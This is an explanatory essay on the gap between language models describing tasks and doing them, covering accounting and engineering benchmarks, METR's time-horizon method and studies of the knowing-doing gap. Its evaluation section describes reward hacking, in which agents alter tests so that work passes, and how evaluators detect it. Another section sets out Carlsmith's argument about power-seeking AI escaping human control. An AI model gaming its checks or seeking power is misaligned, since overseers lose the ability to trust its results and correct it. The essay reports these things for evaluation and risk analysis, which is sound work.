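# Whether language models that can reason about acquiring job skills or designing military technology can also do it

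## What it means to reason about a task without being able to do it

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text and, in most cases, trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. These models can explain how to learn a trade, outline a research project or compare two concepts for a weapon, and much of what they write on such subjects is correct. However, they often fail to carry the work through to a result that somebody can check, and a reader who has seen only the explanation has little way of telling in advance whether a model will succeed.

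Current models can reason about both acquiring job skills and designing military technology. How much of either they can do depends on the work. Mercor, a company that tests AI systems on professional tasks, reports the best scores in its *APEX Benchmarks*. In November 2026 these were 84.2% on multi-hour assignments from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, 71.5% on bookkeeping, and 48.3% on engineering projects of the kind a licensed reviewer has to approve. The tests use different scoring rules, so these scores are only roughly comparable. They also go out of date quickly. When *APEX-Agents* (2026) introduced the banking, consulting and legal test in January, the top score was 24.0%. Mercor has since revised that test, so the rise reflects both better models and changed tasks.

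### Four levels of ability

It helps to separate four levels: describing a task, planning it, doing it once and doing it reliably. Bookkeeping is a good example of all four because it is harmless, takes place almost entirely in documents and software, and produces results an accountant can check.

A model can describe bookkeeping if it can correctly explain things like what an accrual is, why debits must equal credits, and when a company may count a sale as revenue. Models have been able to do this for some time. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which GPT-4, given ten examples in its prompt, averaged 85.1% across four professional accounting exams in 2023.

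Planning means applying that knowledge to a particular case. A plan for a firm's month-end close names the records to collect, the ledgers to compare, the order of the steps and what to do about a mismatch. The plan is still only text, and it can look sound to an experienced accountant while depending on a document that nobody has opened yet.

To measure whether models can produce finished books, Benchek and colleagues built ten fictional companies, each frozen at a month-end close, and had accountants write 160 tasks with about 14 marking criteria apiece. The model received a short request like one a manager might send, usually without file names or a method. In July 2026 the best model met 56.4% of the criteria on average. The highest pass@8 score, the share of tasks a model fully solved in at least one of eight attempts, was only 21.5%, and 58% of the tasks were not fully solved by any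 model in any run. These figures probably understate what models can do with ordinary bookkeeping, because the researchers chose companies whose tasks three leading models had already done badly on.

In one published run, a model made a reasonable plan but did not carry it out well. The task was to reconcile the costs that a law firm had advanced on behalf of its clients. The model, Muse Spark 1.1, planned to find the firm's ledger and its rule for sorting costs, compare the ledger with the general accounts, and check the classifications. It did most of this, over 19 turns and 41 tool calls. It correctly reported that the two records agreed at zero, and it proposed relabelling $2,950 of transactions. But the accountants had built the task around a different error, in which the firm had recorded $23,500 in contract lawyers' fees as an expense instead of an asset. The model retrieved the bills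 but never opened the document that authorised the firm to recover the money, and it treated the zero balance as evidence that nothing was missing. It met 11 of the 24 criteria.

That run failed mainly for lack of one document, but the strongest models usually fail in other ways. Benchek and colleagues sorted 74 failures from the three leading models and found that reasoning errors accounted for 59% to 79% of each model's total, and tool misuse for none. In a typical failure, the model found the right files, often computed the right intermediate figures, and then applied the wrong basis to them. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money.

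In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in a group of smaller or older models. They ran each model's journal entries through a program that does the bookkeeping arithmetic, then compared the result with the balance sheet the model itself reported. DeepSeek Chat's entries led to a correct balance sheet 47.3% of the time, but the one it reported was correct only 6.7% of the time. The individual steps were often good enough, but the model made mistakes in combining them. Woosung Chun, finance chief of the accounting-software firm DualEntry, describes the same pattern in his company's test of 19 models, where some that seemed reasonable on accounting concepts did very badly on bank reconciliation. His firm sells a product that addresses the problem, so his account deserves some caution, but it agrees with the academic results.

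A firm pays a bookkeeper to get the books right reliably, every month. In the July test, no model fully solved more than 2.6% of the tasks in all eight attempts (pass^8). Mistakes also accumulate. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* describes a 2025 experiment with a real software company's accounts, in which the strongest models came within about 1% of a human accountant's balances after the first monthly close but did worse as the months went by. The top score has since risen to 71.5% on a revised set of 100 tasks, but Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* still concludes that leading agents "cannot yet reliably close the books".

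Models are further along in other kinds of work. Mercor (2026) found in September that the most consistent model succeeded in all four attempts on 56.3% of the banking, consulting and legal assignments. Evaluators also use a measure called the time horizon to track how success declines as tasks get longer.

### How a text predictor becomes an agent

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word or word fragment in a text, using an algorithm that adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the right guess more likely. Repeating this over an enormous body of writing teaches the model grammar, facts and many accounts of how people do things. Textbooks and manuals describe finished methods but seldom record how somebody found out why two ledgers disagreed, so this stage favours describing tasks over doing them. Developers then train the model further on examples of good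 answers and on people's judgments of its output, which turns it into an assistant.

Researchers noticed the imbalance early. The 2023 talk *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* distinguishes formal competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of language, from functional competence, which is using language to get things done in the world. Training to predict text had given models nearly all of formal competence, but they still lagged in much of functional competence. Engineers responded with specialised training and outside tools.

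An agent is a language model in a loop with such tools. The surrounding software, or scaffold, passes the task to the model, which writes a request, for example to open a spreadsheet. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the model responds with another request or a final answer. In the bookkeeping test, the agents had 91 tools and up to 500 steps. The model is the same one that answers questions in a chat window, but in the loop its output changes files and posts entries, and it has to work with the results of its early mistakes.

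Better scaffolding does not necessarily close the gap. Benchek and colleagues tried a second scaffold, built to resemble a real accounting deployment, and average scores rose by 1.2 percentage points. In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) gave agents synthetic Brazilian tax filings to audit and a tool that would find many of the planted errors automatically. The instructions named the tool, but in 38% to 42% of runs the agents used all 60 of their allowed actions without reporting anything. The researchers call this result exploratory because a file the agents could access contained hints about the errors, though hints should have made the task easier.

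Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks lets a model practice, so it learns from the results of its own actions as well as from other people's descriptions. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner credits this method for the fast progress in mathematics and programming, where a proof or a piece of code either passes a check or fails. She sees no comparably good signal for planning an event or for business strategy, whose results take years to appear.

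Being able to check a task's results doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to do it either. Theodoro and Theodoro also trained a small model on verified examples of audits, and it learned to produce perfectly formatted reports that contained no findings of its own. Reinforcement learning didn't fix this. The model again contributed nothing in all 30 test runs, even after the researchers corrected the scoring so that attempts no longer all got the same score. The result shows that training can teach a model the form of a piece of work without the substance, but the researchers present it as a diagnosis of one small model, and it shouldn't be read as a limit on large ones.

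### Knowing that and knowing how

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. He attacked the "intellectualist legend", the view that knowing how amounts to knowing that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* treats his arguments as the classic objections to that view. ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don’t Know Know-How* illustrates the distinction with Destin Sandlin, an expert cyclist who immediately understood how a bicycle with reversed steering worked but needed eight months of daily practice to ride it.

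*Knowing how to* (Navarro, 2021) notes that Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson restarted the debate with an intellectualist account in 2001. *Skill in Epistemology II* (Pavese) defines the intellectualist view as the claim that to know how to do a task is to know a true answer to the question of how one could do it oneself. The word "oneself" matters because a language model may have a true answer to how a trained bookkeeper could close the accounts but a poor one to how it could do so itself, given its own tools and its tendency to drop a figure partway through.

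A serious objection to applying the distinction between knowing about a task and knowing how to do it to language models is that, when the product of the work is text, stating the answer may be the same as doing the job. A model that writes out a correct proof has proved the theorem. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) makes this argument for software, because an algorithm is written know-how that the machine reading it can carry out. The objection succeeds for work that a model can finish in a single piece of writing. It is weaker for bookkeeping, even though that also consists almost entirely of words and numbers, because the result depends on a long series of steps that build on each other. A model can state every rule correctly and still produce the wrong balance.

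One way around the dispute is to define a model's knowledge by what it can do, as Yildirim and Paul (2023) do in *From task structures to world models*, where they call it "instrumental knowledge". This definition is useful in practice because it directs evaluators to performance. Explanations are a poor substitute. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) notes that a skilled craftsman often cannot say how she does her work, while a language model produces an articulate explanation whether or not it matches what the model does. People are used to inferring ability from good talk, which is often fair with other people because related skills tend to occur together. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that this does not hold for AI systems, which do very well on some problems and fail on similar ones. Experiments on the knowing-doing gap, in which a model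 names the right action and then takes another, test this inference directly.

### What the two examples can mean

"Acquiring job skills" can mean two things. A model can advise a person who wants to learn bookkeeping on what to study, which certificate employers ask for, and how to practise. This advice is good if it helps the person learn. A model could also acquire the skill itself, so that it does the work better than before, for example because its developers train it on the work or because it keeps notes on the job and uses them. If a model can already keep books, that is little evidence that it could learn an unfamiliar task.

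"Designing military technologies" can likewise mean discussing a concept or producing a design. Someone can discuss a concept by explaining how existing systems work, comparing options or pointing out that a heavier payload shortens the range. Producing a design requires specifying something that works when built. Much engineering work falls between the two, in drawings and calculations that a licensed reviewer would sign. The best agent in Mercor's civilian test of this work scored 48.3%. Even an approved drawing can fail when someone builds from it. Toner describes her husband, a chemist, building a part that does not quite work, finding out why and building another. She doubts that a system without such hands-on experience could match the advice of a scientist who has spent decades in a laboratory. She adds that in military uses an adversary has every incentive to make the AI fail. The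 weapon's design must also withstand the adversary's attempts to defeat it.

### Why the difference matters for AI risk

Both examples come up in arguments about whether AI systems could escape human control. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes one such argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), where he focuses on systems with three properties. The first, advanced capability, means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, business, military and political strategy, hacking, and persuasion. The second, agentic planning, means that the system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. The third, strategic awareness, means that this model is good enough to represent what the system would gain from having more power, for instance from access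 to more computers.

Carlsmith excludes systems that merely generate plans. A text model that completes the sentence "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan" does not qualify, however good the plan, unless it produces the plan to advance some objective of its own. Carlsmith tightened the requirement in a 2025 essay, because a model may be able to plan without its plans driving its behaviour, and may abandon a plan that does drive its behaviour for other priorities before finishing it.

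In terms of the four levels, a model need not meet these conditions all at once. Much of strategic awareness consists of describing and planning, which models already do well, but advanced capability requires execution at a standard well above passable bookkeeping. A model may therefore see that a skill or technology would be useful to it before it can obtain it.

How reassuring this gap is depends partly on how long it lasts. Carlsmith thinks existing agents already meet many of the conditions on agency and motivation, and he expects developers to supply most of the rest on purpose, because an agent would need them to run a company or carry out a new experiment. *General Reasoning in LLMs*, a series of posts on whether models can reason about unfamiliar problems, says that whatever models can do unreliably now, they will probably do reliably later. Weak execution also offers less protection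 when a person does the work, since a model that can only explain an engineering problem may still be of real help to someone with a workshop.

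## How to test whether a model can do what it describes

An evaluator tests whether a model can do what it describes by giving it a task, letting it work and checking the result against a fixed standard. The order of these steps matters because a mistake in an early one makes later measurements unreliable. Much of the method comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests how long a task AI agents can complete on their own. METR works mainly with software, but most of its procedure also applies to bookkeeping or engineering.

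### Fix the outcome that counts as success

Before the first run, the evaluator writes down what result will count as success and who or what will judge it. For a month-end close, success could mean that every balance matches an accountant's and every transaction is in the right account. An evaluator who sets the criteria after the run tends to credit the model for work that a fluent report only mentions. One sign of this problem is that two graders reach different verdicts when they mark the same output separately.

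The instructions also have to match the scoring. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes cases in which agents followed their instructions by aiming for a stated score threshold and lost marks for it. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, it dropped 15 tasks and rewrote the definitions of 40 others. The usual reasons, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, were confusing descriptions, faulty scoring and tasks that were easy to cheat on.

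An automatic test is quick and scores every run the same way, but it checks only what its writer thought of. A reviewer who judges the work as a whole can also consider whether a colleague could use it. Agents do substantially worse when judged this way, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In METR's 2025 follow-up study, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from real open-source projects. It passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing code was ready to merge as is, because of problems such as thin test coverage, formatting and general code quality. METR later asked maintainers to review agents' submissions to SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, and they would have rejected about half of those that had passed the automatic tests. The agents in both studies are at least a year old, so the size of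 the drop may have changed since.

Some work has no automatic test. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models still earned the grade "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. A count of useful designs would have hidden that improvement, which is a good reason to use a graded scale when people judge the work.

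### Test description and execution on the same task

The model gets the same task in two separate sessions. In one, it explains how it would do the work, with the real files available, and an expert marks the explanation without knowing how the execution went. In the other, a fresh session, it does the work. The sessions have to be separate because writing a plan can improve the model's performance. Running the task with and without a written plan measures this effect.

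Comparisons across different tasks are common and misleading. For example, the drop from GPT-4's accounting exam scores to the later month-end results doesn't measure a gap between knowing and doing, because the results came from different models answering different questions. FinBalance avoided this problem by taking both scores from the same model working on the same books.

If a model describes a task well but fails to do it, the evaluator can give it an expert's plan and run the task again. Success suggests that the model's own plan was worse than it looked, while failure at the same point suggests that the model has trouble carrying out the plan. A model may also complete a task by a method it explains badly, so a poor explanation is only weak evidence that it can't do the task.

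### Give the model suitable tools and enough budget

Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes, through prompts, tools, budget or training, to get a model's best performance. Without it, a model may fail a test only because it had no way to open a spreadsheet. METR first runs a new model on a small development set of tasks, where its staff choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then freeze the setup and run the model on a larger, separate test set. An evaluator who keeps adjusting the prompt on the test tasks will get a score that does not hold for new tasks.

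Poor elicitation is usually visible in the record of a run. The agent may repeat a tool call that keeps returning the same error, or hit its limit on tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) while it is still making progress. A simple check is to double the budget and see whether the score rises. In the Brazilian tax audits, many agents ran out of actions. If they had produced reports with a larger allowance, that would have shown that the limit partly caused their failures.

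The scaffold, the software through which a model works on a task, can also affect the result, though often less than people expect. METR ran five models on the same tasks with two versions of its testing software and estimated the length of task at which each model would succeed half the time. For o3, the estimate fell from 94 minutes on the old software to 78 on the new, while for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it rose from 122 to 164. The margins of error were much wider than these differences. In a task-by-task comparison, however, o3 and the older GPT-4o scored significantly higher on the old software. A negative result therefore applies to a model with a particular scaffold, and it becomes more convincing as the evaluator tries more scaffolds.

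### Repeat the runs

Models choose their output partly at random, so an agent that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. Two measures describe what happens over several attempts. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, then:

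pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The evaluator calculates each measure for every task, then averages across tasks. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt at any task. Over eight attempts, pass@8, the chance of at least one success, is 99.6%, and pass^8, the chance that all eight succeed, is 0.4%. Now suppose instead that the agent always succeeds on a third of the tasks, always fails on another third, and has a 50% chance on the rest. Its average success rate on a single attempt is still 50%, but pass@8 falls to 66.5% and pass^8 rises to 33.5%.

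| Tasks in the test | One attempt | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All coin flips | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| One third certain successes, one third certain failures, one third coin flips | 50% | 67% | 33% |

An evaluator who reported only the 50% would miss the difference between an agent that *cannot* do some of the work and one that can do it, but not *reliably*. The coin-flip agent can eventually do almost everything, if someone can recognise the successful attempt. A proof checker makes this easy for a mathematical proof, but finding out which of eight versions of a company's accounts is right may take as long as doing the accounts. For work of that kind, pass^k is the more useful number. The agent with the mixed record gains much less from retries, but an employer who knew which third of the tasks it always gets right could hand those over.

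Real models look more like the mixed case. METR examined GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the length at which its overall success rate was 50%. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on about a third, and varied on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data and finds the same pattern across many models. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the model either succeeded every time or failed every time. The expected figure would be about 60% if the chance of success depended only on a task's length and each run were independent. Extra runs on the same task therefore add less information than one would expect from their number, and an evaluator with a limited budget will often learn more from a wider range of tasks.

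For some work, models can solve far more tasks occasionally than they can reliably. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, looked at 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably.

Eight straight failures do not prove that a model cannot do a task. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would fail all eight 43% of the time. Eight failures do make a success rate above about 31% unlikely. By the same calculation, eight successes are consistent with a true rate as low as about 69%.

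### Compare with timed people

A score means little until the evaluator knows how hard the task is for a person. To measure this, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on the tasks. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to work as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. Times of one hour and four hours have a geometric mean of two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half.

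The people METR times to measure a task's length have no background knowledge of the project, much like a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knows the system could finish what METR calls a two-hour task much faster. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could replace that employee should therefore time the employee.

Human completion times are often missing or rough, particularly for long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR could not obtain a valid time for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Of the 31 tasks estimated at eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five. In a March note, METR (2026) puts 80% of individual timings within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four.

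People also fail, so it is unfair to demand perfection only from the model. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes finding the longest tasks on which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. This is a sensible way to test whether a model could replace people, and it shows faster growth in time horizons than METR's own measure. Its weakness is that the human failures are an unreliable measure of ability. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) explains that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, which is why it left failed attempts out of its time estimates.

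### Check for cheating and leaked answers

An agent can sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, for example by changing the test instead of repairing the code. Evaluators call this reward hacking. The usual signs are a perfect score on a surprisingly short run, or a transcript in which the agent spends its time on the scoring files. METR searches its transcripts with language models and keywords, and staff also look for suspect runs by hand. Several people then review each suspect run and decide whether to rescore it.

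Answers can leak into a model's training data or into the files it can reach during the test. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, so one check for leaks is to leave out the public ones. For most models, doing so changed the estimated 50% point by no more than 5% to 10%, but for Claude Opus 4.6 the estimate fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

This difference probably doesn't come from a leak, although it looks as if it does. METR traced almost all of it to a few public machine-learning tasks in which the agent has to make something run better or faster. Opus 4.6 does especially well on other tasks of this type, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public ones. METR explains that a few tasks can change the result a lot. An evaluator who finds a gap like this should check which tasks cause it before accusing anyone.

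Training can raise a model's benchmark scores even when the test questions haven't leaked. Developers can use almost any automatically graded task for reinforcement learning, so a model may have practised on tasks similar to those in the benchmark. A critic writing in Transformer raises this objection to METR's comparison of several benchmarks, saying that the leading labs aggressively tune their models for all of them. People outside the labs can't easily measure how much this practice affects scores. The best defence is to write new tasks based on the work the model would have to do.

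### How METR computes a time horizon

METR combines these measurements into a single figure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled human time, at which a model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate. The calculation starts with a human time for each task and the model's success rate over repeated runs, usually six or eight. METR plots success against the logarithm of human time and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% on short tasks towards zero on long ones. The METR note gives the formula, which can be written as:

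P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which the formula gives a 50% chance of success), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Two models with the same 50% horizon can have very different 80% horizons if their slopes differ. If both have a 50% horizon of eight hours, the 80% horizon is two hours for a model with a β of 1, but only 30 minutes for one with a β of 0.5. Someone who needs dependable work would much prefer the model with the steeper curve, although a chart of 50% horizons would place both at the same height.

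METR weights the tasks so that a large family of similar ones does not dominate the estimate. To calculate the margin of error, it repeatedly resamples the families, tasks and runs and refits the curve. In its January note, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its author wrote that he did not know whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

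### What a time horizon does not mean

An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person eight hours, though people often read it as eight hours of independent work by the machine. Agents that succeed usually finish several times faster. A task counts as long only if its steps depend on each other, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are still a one-hour task repeated a thousand times.

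A model's time horizon for software does not apply to other work either. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. It put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In some fields, the time a task takes a person does not predict a model's success at all. OpenAI found no correlation between models' success on freelance software jobs and the jobs' prices, which one would expect to rise with the hours involved.

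Some tasks shorter than a model's time horizon are still unsafe to delegate to it. Some work is worth automating only above 98% reliability, particularly when mistakes are serious and hard to spot. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, with well under 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

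By spring 2026, METR's tasks were too short to measure the strongest models reliably. Locating the 50% point requires many tasks that the model fails as well as many that it completes. According to Metavert, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours, and none takes more than 30. METR (2026) described the set as nearly saturated in its February progress report. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it reported an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The November update adds much longer tasks.

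Longer tasks may not fully solve the problem. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that several people can usually split a month of software work, but not the debugging of a single fault. If most large projects are bundles of shorter tasks, an agent that could reliably do two weeks of work might make progress on projects of almost any size. She doubts that dividing projects this way will fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project and splitting it cleanly is itself a long job. Her colleague Tom Cunningham has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to do it.

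### How well the statistics hold up

The logistic curve is convenient, but nothing in how models work requires it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both METR's logistic curve and an exponential-decay curve to results on mathematical programming puzzles. The two curves ranked the models almost identically. The paper still treats the horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on the human baseline and the kind of task.

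Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the curve METR fits to their results. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Across the reasonable alternative analyses METR tried, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. He also shows that four statistical models can fit METR's past data equally well and give very different forecasts.

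The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian question whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each person's ability. They let the data determine how difficulty varies with the logarithm of human time instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. Increasing a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

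This correction matters mostly for models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons lay in the flat region. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, the results also matched METR's published trend almost perfectly. METR's chart therefore seems to rank models well by ability on these tasks, but the minutes and hours on its axis are less trustworthy. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could have another flat or steep stretch among longer tasks, where there is not yet enough data to detect one.

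Uncertainty in the human times also affects the horizons more than their trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried that uncertainty through to the final figures. The doubling time, meaning how long the leading horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all tasks equally moves every model's horizon up or down together, so it doesn't change the trend. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time too. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check.

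## Planning a task and carrying it out

When an agent fails, its final score does not show whether it chose the wrong plan or carried out the right one badly. Researchers can separate the two by comparing what the model says with what it does, by supplying the plan, or by letting the model make the decisions while something else carries them out. The difference matters because a better plan won't help an agent that already has a good one but loses its place while following it.

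### Whether language models can plan

Researchers first disagreed about whether language models can plan. In PlanBench, a test that Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model must give a series of moves that turns one arrangement of blocks into another, and a program checks that the moves are legal and reach the goal. In 2023, GPT-4 solved about a third of these problems. When the researchers replaced the words for blocks and moves with unrelated ones but kept the logic the same, it solved almost none. This suggested that GPT-4 relied more on familiar wording than on working out the effect of each move. Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models can't plan, but can help with planning if a separate program checks what they propose.

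Reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length in writing before they answer, soon weakened that claim. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, solved about 98% of the ordinary block problems and just over half of the disguised ones, though it did much worse on problems that needed 20 moves or more. A long plan can fail because the model chose a bad strategy, or because it chose a good one and lost track of where the blocks were. PlanBench scores don't distinguish these causes, so researchers later tried to measure execution separately.

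### Stating the right action and taking another

A model can fail to follow its own advice even on a task with a single step. In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) asked two models whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11. Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is larger and calculated that 9.11 minus 9.9 is 0.21. GPT-4o also chose 9.11 and defended the answer by citing software versions. Yet both models could explain how to compare decimals by lining up the points and comparing digit by digit from the left. Claude even used the same two numbers as a worked example and compared them correctly.

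GPT-4o's defence suggests that it treated the numbers as software versions. Version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9, and models are trained on a lot of text about software. A lesson on decimals makes clear which kind of number is meant, but the question alone does not.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured the knowing-doing gap over many more decisions. They used a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly presses one of several buttons, each with its own random payout, and tries to collect as much as possible. A good player has to spend some turns on buttons it knows little about. A rule called UCB (upper confidence bound) does this by giving every button a score, which in its usual form is:

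score = average payout so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of turns so far and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The second term is large for a button the player has hardly tried and shrinks with each press.

The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out the rule, calculate the scores and then act on them. It played 64 games of 50 turns. The model's calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. When they did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (64% according to the paper's introduction).

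When the researchers had the model try every button at the start, its results came close to those of the UCB rule. The model could use information once it had it. Its weakness was that it tended not to give up a known payout to learn more.

After reinforcement learning, the smallest Gemma model tried more of the buttons, and its average result at tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moved at random rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win. But Schmied and colleagues trained only the two smaller models, not the 27B model in which they had measured the knowing-doing gap. All three are far weaker than current models.

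More recent work looks for the gap inside the network. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The model could see the whole map at every step. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the model's position and the state of the key and door from its internal activity. They also used its choices to estimate how much it valued each situation. They then defined the belief-action gap as:

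gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the action taken

Both values depend on what the model appears to believe, so the gap can be zero even when the action is mistaken. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the model answer immediately and 0.268 when they let it reason first. In three cases they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and walked into it anyway.

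The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimated values predicted the model's behaviour poorly. They predicted its action 29.2% of the time before it reasoned, barely better than guessing among four directions, and 45.2% of the time afterwards. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from a better estimate of the model's values. The study also covers only one fairly small model and one map.

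Agents that use tools have related problems. Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, used OpenAI's o3 to direct two physical robots. Occasionally o3 explained how to do a feasible task but never moved the robot. The researchers don't report how often this happened, but it was enough of a problem that they added another model to read the log and tell the agent to keep working.

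In other cases the agent acts, but in a form the software can't use. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which agents understood a request and chose the right tool, but filled in its fields in the user's language when the tool expected English. GPT-5's error rate was 13.5% for requests in English and 28.5% for those in Chinese. A reader who saw only the agent's stated plan would have missed these errors.

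### Keeping to a declared plan

On longer tasks, an agent can state a sensible plan and then stray from it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three recent open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Tasks from four benchmarks covered household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld), websites (Mind2Web and WebArena) and software repairs (SWE-bench Verified). Each model wrote a plan, then worked in an ordinary agent loop with the plan in view. A program checked whether the agent had carried out all the plan's scorable steps in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between.

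On three of the benchmarks, the agents kept to their plans in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model. On WebArena, they did so in 42% to 68%. They followed longer plans much less often. DeepSeek's agent on Mind2Web followed 39% of its plans with four or five steps, 31% of those with six or seven, and 10% of those with eight to ten. This is roughly the pattern expected if it kept to each step about 80% of the time. The rate fell faster for Gemma's agent on ALFWorld, from 50% for plans of four or five steps to 5% for plans of six or seven.

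An agent is sometimes right to leave its plan, as when it finds the drawer empty and looks somewhere else, but the checking program can't distinguish a sensible change from a lapse. To see whether the drift did any harm, Oota and colleagues compared the ordinary loop with software that enforced the structure of the plan, for example by giving the model one subgoal at a time. With enforcement, the success rate rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench.

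Enforcement probably accounts for only part of the gain on ALFWorld. Some of it may come from having more attempts, because the structure that worked best there was search, in which the software carries out several candidate plans and a judge picks the most promising result. The models were also poor at choosing a structure themselves. For every combination of model and benchmark, using the best single structure on all tasks beat letting the model choose.

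### How small errors compound

Suppose that a task has n steps, that an agent gets each step right with probability p, and that it never recovers from a mistake. If the steps are independent, its chance of finishing correctly is p^n. The longest task it can complete with a success rate of s is then:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
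| 95% | 14 | 4 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
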